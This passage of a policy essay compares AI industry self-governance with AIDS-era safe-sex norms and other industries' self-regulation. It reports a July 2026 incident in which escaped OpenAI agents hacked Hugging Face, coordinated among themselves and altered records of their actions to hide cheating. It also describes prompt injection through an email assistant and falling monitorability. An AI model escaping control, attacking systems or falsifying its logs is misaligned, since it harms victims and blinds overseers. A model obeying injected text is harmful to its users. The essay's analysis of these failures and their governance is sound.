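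On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked others to do what Coxon and Robinson had done. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that a responsible company must win the race before an irresponsible one does, because he thinks no company or country is ready to safely build the AI they are racing towards.

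Readers can follow this advice, but it requires sacrifice, as Bengio acknowledged. He said he had avoided facing the dangers of his own work for years because he loved doing it. He also has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit the kind of people he was addressing. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

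There are good reasons to stay, and Bengio conceded that people inside have far more information and resources than the public does. Korbak, for example, helped find out why monitorability had dropped in Astra and similar models, which an outsider without access to them could hardly have done. The people most likely to respond to a call addressed to those who "prioritize safety" are also the ones a company most needs to keep. If they all left and the less worried engineers stayed, development might continue at much the same speed with fewer people objecting.

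But the same reasoning can keep someone in a job indefinitely. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and put their heads down. An employee could test his reasoning by deciding in advance what the company would have to do to make him leave. Without some such limit, he could use "I can do more good inside" to justify staying however badly the company behaved.

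Benton took a middle course, leaving Anthropic for METR, where he planned to assess the companies from outside. He wrote that safety researchers feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He doubts there will be enough political will to restrain AI while the public cannot see inside the companies, and he hopes independent checks can change that.

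Coxon, Robinson and Benton all left before Bengio's letter appeared, so none of them was following it. It would be hard to tell who did, since people leave AI companies for many reasons and most don't publish theirs.

### Security advice from volunteers

Far more people build products on AI models than train the models, and they can draw on a long tradition of free security advice. Volunteers at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, have published a list of the ten most serious security risks for websites since 2003. In August 2023, within months of the first wave of chatbot products, they published a similar list for applications that use large language models. Nearly 500 people joined the group that wrote it, and more than 125 contributed actively.

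*Prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, is at the top of the list. If a company gives an AI assistant access to its email, a stranger could send a message telling it to forward confidential files. The assistant might do so, because a model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text it is only supposed to read.

Nobody has found a complete defence against these attacks, so the volunteers also advise developers on limiting the damage when one succeeds. They recommend giving the assistant only the tools and permissions it needs, and having a person approve important actions such as sending money or deleting files. A programmer can withhold the password to the payroll system without knowing why the model is so easily fooled, just as gay men in 1983 could use condoms without knowing what caused AIDS.

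The writers are also much like their readers. Many are security engineers or developers who would have to deal with an attack on their own systems, though some work for firms that sell security products and benefit if customers are worried. The reader can usually act alone, or after persuading one manager. But when a careless developer exposes customers' data, those customers bear much of the harm, and they have no say in whether the developer follows the list.

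The list is clearly well known, but it is hard to show that it works. Security firms advertise that their products cover all ten risks, and developers now test for the main one, prompt injection, which has a section in OpenAI's report on Astra. But OpenAI would have had reason to test for such an obvious problem without the list, and a firm's sales page doesn't show what its customers do.

The older list for websites gives a better idea of what to expect. The payment card industry's security standard, which shops must meet to take cards, has cited OWASP's guidance as an example of good practice. Volunteers' advice thus became part of a rule with commercial penalties, without involving a legislature. Yet injection attacks, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a website's form or search box, have appeared in every edition of the list since 2003. They fell from first place in 2017 to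 third in 2021, but the list only ranks risks against each other, so the fall may not mean there were fewer attacks.

### People harmed by chatbots

Some AI users have already been harmed and have begun to help each other. Étienne Brisson, a young man from Quebec, started the Human Line Project in 2025 after a relative went into hospital with delusions that developed during long conversations with a chatbot. The project collects people's stories and runs an online support group for people with similar experiences and their families.

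Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Ontario, became one of its best-known members. Over three weeks in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described the theory to Google's Gemini chatbot, which replied that it was almost certainly not real.

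A practical lesson from that story is to take the idea to someone, or at least something, that has not spent three weeks agreeing with you. A doctor might give the same advice, but someone who believes he has made a great discovery may listen more readily to a man who once believed the same of himself. Callen and Berkowitz had a similar advantage when they told gay men what AIDS was like.

Other groups deal with compulsive use. On Reddit, people who spend hours a day talking to fictional AI characters have set up groups to help each other stop. One founder, Aspen Deguzman, was 18 and had struggled to quit Character.AI, a popular app for such conversations. Members suggest deleting the app or finding something else to do in the evening. They also count the days since they last used it and admit when they go back.

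These users are the closest match to the pamphlet writers. They have suffered the harm and write for others at risk of it. Readers can follow their advice without anyone else's cooperation, and it protects them even if no AI company changes what it does.

Their advice could still be wrong. A person with severe delusions may need urgent medical care, and a friendly forum could delay it. Forum posts also don't show how often the advice works. People who quit easily have little reason to stay in the group, and people who give up trying to quit may stop posting out of embarrassment, so readers mostly hear from those who are still trying.

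Some users write both warnings for other users and demands on developers. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alongside families who blamed ChatGPT for the deaths of relatives. He could warn other users about long conversations, but only OpenAI could change how the model responded in them.

### Who has to act?

| Text or group | Who wrote it | Who has to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI staff, including executives | US government and other countries | Companies endorsed it; no system for pacing yet |
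| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Current and former AI staff | AI companies | Partial changes to company policy; later some legal protection |
| *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Researchers at companies and institutes | Developers, including the writers' own employers | OpenAI publishes measurements, but monitorability is falling |
| Bengio's letter | A scientist outside the companies | The reader | Some staff had already left; its own effect is unknown |
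| OWASP's list | Volunteer security experts | The reader, or the reader's employer | Well known; effect on attacks unclear |
| User support groups | People harmed by chatbots, and their families | The reader | Members report trying the advice; success rate unknown |

The texts that advise readers on their own actions mostly cover dangers a reader can reduce alone, such as a badly secured email assistant or a chatbot that reinforces someone's delusions. AI staff worry most about losing control of very advanced systems, but on that danger they have mainly written requests to governments and employers. Bengio's letter is the exception, though a single resignation does little to reduce the danger.

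AI staff could write more for each other than they have. For example, researchers could publish a list of designs they would refuse to work on, and ask colleagues at other companies to refuse too. Korbak, Wang and Balesni came close when they wrote that frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that make models even harder to monitor. But they addressed their letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, and none of them worked at OpenAI by then.

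## Which conditions of the AIDS case are missing in AI?

AI staff have mostly asked governments and employers to act because they can't reduce the worst dangers alone. In the AIDS epidemic, by contrast, a gay man who used a condom protected himself, and a couple could use one without anyone else's help. Condoms were cheap, deaths were visible, men heard the advice from institutions they trusted, and nobody gained much by refusing. These six conditions sustained the condom norm, and some of them hold for AI developers with some dangers. But a developer's precautions against the dangers of the most advanced models mainly protect other people, and its rivals may gain a lot by not taking them.

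### Who the precaution protects

A man or a company has a selfish reason to take a precaution alone if:

**own share of the harm × harm avoided > cost of the precaution + business lost to rivals**

The harm avoided equals the size of the harm times how much the precaution lowers its probability. For a man, "business" means partners who go elsewhere. The numbers below are illustrative, apart from the infection rate of 18% a year and the estimate that condoms prevent seven in ten infections.

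In 1983, an uninfected gay man in San Francisco could lower his yearly risk of infection from 18% to 5.4%, or by 12.6 percentage points, by using condoms every time. If infection would shorten his life by 30 years, a year of condom use would gain him 3.8 years on average. He might dislike condoms enough to give up two months of life to avoid using them for a year, and another month to keep the partners who turn him down over them. The gain would still be about 15 times those three months, before counting anyone he might have infected.

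The inequality fails for a man who already has HIV, because nearly all the benefit goes to his partner. It can also fail for an uninfected man once treatment is available. If his yearly risk is 1% and infection would shorten his life by three years, using condoms for a year gains him about eight days of life, much less than the three months of life he would give up to avoid using them.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model that could cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, including the loss of the whole company, so the company would bear 5% of the harm. A precaution that lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to the world but only $5 billion to the company. The precaution costs $3 billion in staff and computing power, and it slows the company down enough to lose $10 billion of business to rivals.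 A company that cares only about its own value would not take the precaution, because the total cost of $13 billion exceeds the $5 billion benefit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of gap as a market failure and adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that could escape blame for the damage would bear even less than 5% of it.

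Executives also have a strong personal reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, since they and their families would die too. This probably explains some of their calls for a slowdown. But a man who used condoms removed most of his own risk, whereas an executive who slows down removes only the danger that his company adds. If he expects a rival to build the same thing six months later, he may think he has gained almost nothing.

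### Liability, insurance and customers

The company in the example would take the precaution if one of the numbers changed enough.

| Change | Company's own gain | Cost of the precaution | Business lost to rivals | Does the company act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | No |
| Courts make it pay for the damage afterwards | $5 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | No |
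| The law makes it insure against $1 trillion of harm to others | $15 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Large customers insist on the precaution | $5 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Every rival has to take it too | $5 billion | $3 billion | None | Yes |

Liability does nothing here because the company already loses everything it has in the catastrophe. It works much better for smaller accidents. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly probability of a $20 billion accident by ten percentage points. The precaution is worth $100 million a year to the company if it bears 5% of the harm, and $2 billion a year if courts make it pay for all the harm. The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act would therefore do most to prevent accidents that a developer could survive.

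Insurance can do more about a catastrophe because the company pays the premium in advance. In the table, the insurer sees that the company has taken the precaution and lowers the premium by $10 billion, which is 1% of $1 trillion. But no private insurer could credibly promise to pay $1 trillion, and insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

Customers already encourage some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should push AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and notes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on a better product. For example, a business wants an AI agent that does not delete its files. But the paper argues that frontier developers are neglecting research into less likely but catastrophic risks. Customers have little reason to pay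 more for a model that is less likely to harm strangers.

The last row of the table shows why a chief executive can sincerely want a rule for the whole industry but refuse to follow it alone, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. If every rival has to follow the rule too, the company spends $3 billion to gain $5 billion. An insincere executive could also ask for such a rule, since asking takes little effort.

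### What one company can achieve alone

A developer can reduce some harms on its own, including those its chatbot causes users, just as a couple can by using a condom. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT responds to someone who seems deluded, and ChatGPT's users will be safer whatever Google or Meta does. Developers still face commercial pressure, because some users may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. But the people harmed are mostly customers, who can complain, leave or sue, as Allan Brooks did.

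Accidents in training and testing are harder, because a developer can prevent its own but not those of its rivals. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 19%, and if all five do, it falls to 5%. A developer that acts alone does some good, but everyone, including its own staff, still faces most of the original danger.

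For other dangers, one developer's precautions may achieve almost nothing. A *weakest-link risk* stays high as long as even one actor skips the precaution. If four developers' models refuse to help make a biological weapon but a fifth developer's model helps, an attacker can use the fifth. Similarly, someone who wants to steal a model can target whichever copy has the worst security.

The four careful developers may still delay the danger. If the fifth model is a year behind, the world has an extra year to improve its defences before a model that dangerous is easy to get. The leading developer's precautions therefore help more the further ahead it is. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants that developer to slow down, because slowing down shrinks its lead.

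### What rivals gain by refusing

If a man insisted on safe sex and a prospective partner chose someone less careful, he lost only an evening, whereas an AI developer that slows down could lose its position in one of the world's most valuable industries.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. In the main scenario, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three developers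 together, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan adds up the monthly danger into a total and asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce it before a developer accepted the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A developer racing two others wants 8.3 points:

- 0.25 points because its profits arrive a month later
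- 0.5 points because two thirds of the danger it adds falls on its rivals
- 7.5 points because it is less likely to win the prize

The large figure for the prize is partly an assumption, because the 75% is a scenario, not a forecast, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. With a starting risk of 25%, the developer wants only 1.7 points instead of 8.3. The model also counts only harm to the companies, so even the common rule might be too fast for the public.

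Gan also considers what happens if one developer slows to the pace of the common rule alone. Its two rivals slow down a little, cutting the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. If the scenario were right, acting alone would bring a large benefit, but it would also make the company much less likely to win the prize.

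Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a more hopeful answer in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking companies can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both companies risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that research. The companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, they can both hold back without a government, because each knows that a race would probably ruin both.

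Two evenly matched companies would do better by keeping pace with safety research only if racing were risky enough for them. Suppose racing would make both companies' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as the companies could at full speed. Keeping pace with it would give them 10% growth, which is better for them only if racing exposes them to a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. At a risk of 5% a year, they would do better by racing, even though that risk would be appalling for everyone else.

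Fudenberg and Koh found that this cooperation is also harder to sustain when a company can hide its latest abilities for a while, since it can build a lead before its rival responds. Real developers often test models for months before releasing them. One company may also fear disaster less than its rival does, and could keep going.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to what their opponent had done before, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Chief executives have boards, lawyers and far more to lose than people in a simplified game, but the result suggests that the company in second place may be the hardest to persuade.

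Hardly anyone seems to have compared the governance of HIV and AI directly. The closest is *Governance, regulation and guardrails* (Adeleke, 2026), a talk on AI in HIV care given at the 2026 international AIDS conference by a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance. Adeleke argued that testing for bias and protecting privacy cost money, so without binding rules careful developers lose to careless ones. The talk was about chatbots and prediction tools for clinics, and did not discuss the safe-sex guides. Adeleke did call for affected communities to oversee the AI systems used in HIV programmes, which is similar to what the Denver Principles demanded.

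### Cheap and expensive precautions

Some AI precautions let a developer keep training models, much as condoms let men keep having sex, but they are not cheap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

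OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. That is a considerable expense, but a large developer can afford it. Anthropic likewise found the burden of its stricter protections reasonable.

Slowing down is more like giving up sex, and even fear of AIDS did not lead more gay men in New York to abstain. Developers have been much more willing to pay for monitoring than to stop training for long. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that delays a model by three months can still sell the old one, but it suggests that norms will form more easily around precautions that let the work continue.

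### Warnings before the worst happens

AIDS deaths were hard to ignore, and the CDC could count them. They were also a very late warning, because HIV had been spreading for years before doctors noticed the disease.

AI developers have an advantage over gay men in the early AIDS epidemic because they can get warnings much faster. A company that monitors its agents properly might learn of a dangerous action within the hour, and could then fix the problem before releasing the model.

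Nobody has a reliable count of AI incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done things outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many were not yet public, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. The public can learn very little from such a total, because it mixes harmless attempts with serious failures and comes without the number of tests the companies ran.

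Public records of AI incidents depend on what reporters find out. The incident monitor behind OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) classified that case from a press article. A monitor that relies on the press can't classify an incident that a company keeps quiet. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. This would be a modest start on the kind of reporting doctors were already doing for AIDS in 1981.

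Even with better counts of AI harms, people might get no warning of the worst one. AIDS deaths resembled one another, so people could learn from a few hundred what to expect from thousands more. A model able to cause a global catastrophe might fail in a way no earlier model could have, and there might be no second case to learn from. Models can also interfere with the evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, agents altered records of their own actions to hide what they thought would count as cheating.

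Small incidents may still reveal habits in AI models that could cause larger ones, such as ignoring limits when a task is difficult. If so, companies can work on those habits now, though nobody yet knows how well fixes for today's models will carry over to much more capable ones.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in change practice?

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 had joined the attack. The companies and the public could see that something had gone badly wrong, so the incident is a fair test of whether a visible failure makes developers more careful.

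OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. It did not discover until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents.

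OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, tightened the isolation of its test systems and extended the monitoring described above. It acknowledged that it had not previously monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. As with the San Francisco men surveyed in 1983, seeing the damage seems to have persuaded OpenAI after advice had failed.

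An existing rule may have contributed to the pause, along with the shock of the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and its written safety policy committed it to pause development if a model reached that level.

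*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic at first said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

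Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security goals before it returned to its old job. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September, and Axios concluded that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

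In late September OpenAI announced another pause in training its most capable models, until it had more safeguards in place. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the company also cancelled the model's October release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Cancelling a launch costs more than buying better monitoring, so the cancellation is the best evidence that the company's practice changed.

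An incident that publicly embarrasses developers can therefore make them act within weeks. It is too early to say how long the change will last. Gay men kept seeing friends die for more than a decade, yet many grew tired of condoms. Developers may relax much sooner if a few months pass without another break-in, particularly if a competitor releases a better model.

### Institutions that developers trust

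AI has some independent institutions that developers take seriously, much as gay men trusted their own newspapers and clinics. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. Anthropic has arranged for METR to review its incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported unauthorised actions by one of Anthropic's models.

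These institutions depend on the developers in a way that the gay organisations did not depend on any company. A gay newspaper could print advice even if a bathhouse owner objected. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts, and OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, one of whom said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and this probably made such work harder.

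Developers have good reasons to limit access, since the records may contain trade secrets or show others how to carry out an attack. An evaluator with a legal right to see the records wouldn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill, and could still keep such details confidential.

### What makes AI easier

Governing AI is easier than changing gay men's sex lives in at least one respect, because there are far fewer people to persuade. The condom norm had to reach hundreds of thousands of men, many of whom met as strangers and never saw each other again. In September 2026 the heads of the six companies that signed the White House agreement could all meet in one room. They deal with each other repeatedly, and each would soon hear if another publicly broke an agreement.

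In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of racing developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Even a race between two is unsafe, and no Chinese developers were at the White House meeting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may be reluctant to adopt measures that slow their own companies if they think other countries are not doing the same.

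Developers also write their safety policies down, so anyone can read one and ask whether the company has followed it, whereas nobody could check what a couple did in private. OpenAI's pause over Astra was easier to judge because the company had said beforehand what it would do. However, OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached the threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now changing the policy. The new version could be stricter, and readers will at least be able to compare it with the old one.

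Governments are paying attention much earlier than they did with AIDS, though the US government has asked for less than it first planned. Its June 2026 executive order asks for 30 days of access to new models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

This attention has not yet extended to the race itself. September's agreement provides for monitoring and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if developers raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would respond by racing harder. With a common limit on speed, the same effort would reduce it to 4%.

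Nolan reports that smaller developers are unhappy about the government's secret rulebook for reviewing new models, and that critics warn officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Secrecy also makes it harder for a norm to form. A man could use a condom knowing that his partner had heard the same advice, but a developer that cannot read the rules cannot tell whether its rivals are following them.

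## Do other cases of self-governance fit AI better?

Gay men wrote rules that protected themselves, while an AI developer's rules mostly protect other people. Biologists, DNA manufacturers, chemical companies and nuclear operators are more like AI developers, because each group put outsiders in danger and wrote its own rules to reduce that danger, with very uneven results.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed putting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that such work might give harmless microbes cancer genes or antibiotic resistance, and that the microbes could escape from an ordinary city laboratory.

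In 1974 a committee led by Berg published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the hazards better. David Baltimore, a biologist at MIT, recalled of some experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". Most of the field complied. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

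About 140 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, then met for four days in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed on conditions for going ahead, with physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

The moratorium is the best precedent for the promise Anthropic withdrew, because scientists did stop work they wanted to do. But they were mostly academics, and a biologist who waited might lose some credit to a rival, though the rival was waiting too. Journals supported the moratorium, and the people who called for it ran laboratories and could halt their own experiments.

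### The public and the experts

Critics object to who made the decisions at Asilomar. Blue and Hogan argue that such meetings let a technology's developers decide which questions count. The scientists discussed containment, a technical problem they knew how to solve, and everyone else learned afterwards what they had decided. On this view, the public should help decide what a technology is for, and people who stand to gain from it should not set the terms alone.

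Berg replied that the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that experts could do something about. He credited it with making laboratories safer and with avoiding strict government regulation. Safer laboratories are a real achievement, but avoiding regulation will not reassure anyone who suspects that this was the meeting's purpose.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the public could have taken part earlier. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* reports that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a special hearing on the evening the federal guidelines came out. The city set up a review board, which met in public twice a week that autumn while Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to non-specialists. If the board could not agree on rules acceptable to the city council, the city might ban the research completely. In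 February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular inspections.

Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. That might have happened under almost any rules, because Harvard and MIT are in the city, but the ordinance evidently did not drive the scientists away.

Some of Asilomar's organisers later had doubts about repeating it. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, participants concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become polarised and scientists had commercial conflicts of interest. Both are true of AI now. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, nevertheless held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar in 2017, which produced 23 voluntary principles. In 2023 it published an open letter asking developers to stop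 training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the leading developers carried on.

### Companies that sell DNA

By the early 2000s a laboratory could order custom DNA from a company. In 2002 scientists in New York State showed they could build working poliovirus from synthetic material, and a few companies began checking orders for dangerous sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used a made-up company name and a London home address to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome. The piece contained 78 of the genome's 185,000 letters and was harmless, but the story embarrassed the whole industry.

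Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common checks, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five German companies founded another group and wrote a code under which human experts reviewed suspicious matches. Human review was expensive, and in 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a cheaper method that was fully automatic and less thorough. Critics attacked it, and the two companies dropped it within about two months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, the consortium's members agreed to check orders against a database of regulated pathogens and to supply genes from those pathogens only to legitimate laboratories.

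So competition did begin to lower the standard, but the industry then reversed course. Bad publicity probably helped, as did large drug companies, which bought a lot of DNA and pressed their suppliers to screen.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. This is a weakest-link risk, because a buyer rejected by one company can try another. More encouragingly, large Chinese manufacturers, including BGI, have joined the consortium and say they screen, although China has no national screening rules.

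The US government was slow to require screening. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, but President Trump ordered a replacement in 2025. The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must use screening software that a government agency has tested. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 18 years after the consortium began, and it still won't cover privately funded buyers.

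Companies that already screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids compete with firms that skip the checks, and several American manufacturers support a law requiring screening across the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for the same thing. The AI executives gave up little by signing, because the law would bind another industry. It would bind the manufacturers who support it, though it would also raise costs for their cheaper rivals.

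### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme resembles AI safety frameworks more closely, and researchers have measured its results.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to accept.

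*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains how little this required. The codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

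To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires from factories. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Their data, from 1987 to 1996, covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme started, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the programme may not have made anyone worse. But that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. None of the tests showed that membership helped.

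Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the association could have cited much cleaner chemical plants as evidence that its programme worked. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme deserved no obvious credit.

King and Lenox suspected that some companies used membership as a smokescreen. Outsiders can't tell from membership alone which companies have done the work, and joining may reduce the pressure on a company to do it.

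King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the programme later improved. The industry resisted the findings at first, then introduced outside verification and a way to discipline members. Later research suggested that members' management systems had begun to reduce toxic waste. King is not neutral, since he believes his study helped cause the improvement, but the order of events he describes is plausible.

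Congress and the association were considering chemical accidents at about the same time. The Clean Air Act came to require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what could go wrong and write a prevention plan. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note that these requirements have much in common with Responsible Care. California's AI law takes a similar approach, also requiring companies to write a plan.

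AI companies also mostly assess themselves, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes their self-regulation as having no independent certifier. The external auditors promised at the White House could change that. But auditors who only check whether a company has a procedure would still miss the kind of thing King and Lenox found, which took ten years of compulsory reports on what factories released.

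### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Claims Journal (2010), a panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry create its own safety body. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. It sends teams to inspect plants, trains staff, analyses mishaps and shares the lessons with other operators.

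Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The country has had no serious accident at a nuclear power plant since 1979. Because every utility joined, researchers have no non-members to compare them with and cannot easily separate INPO's effect from the regulator's. INPO's own head of strategy gives the utilities' staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). A 1998 MIT study did estimate that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO says even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation also saves utilities money.

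This worked better than Responsible Care because the operators knew that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that the industry cancelled 100 planned plants after Three Mile Island. Federal liability law also makes the owners of the other reactors help pay for a large accident, so they became, in Devanney's words, "the effective insurers of each other".

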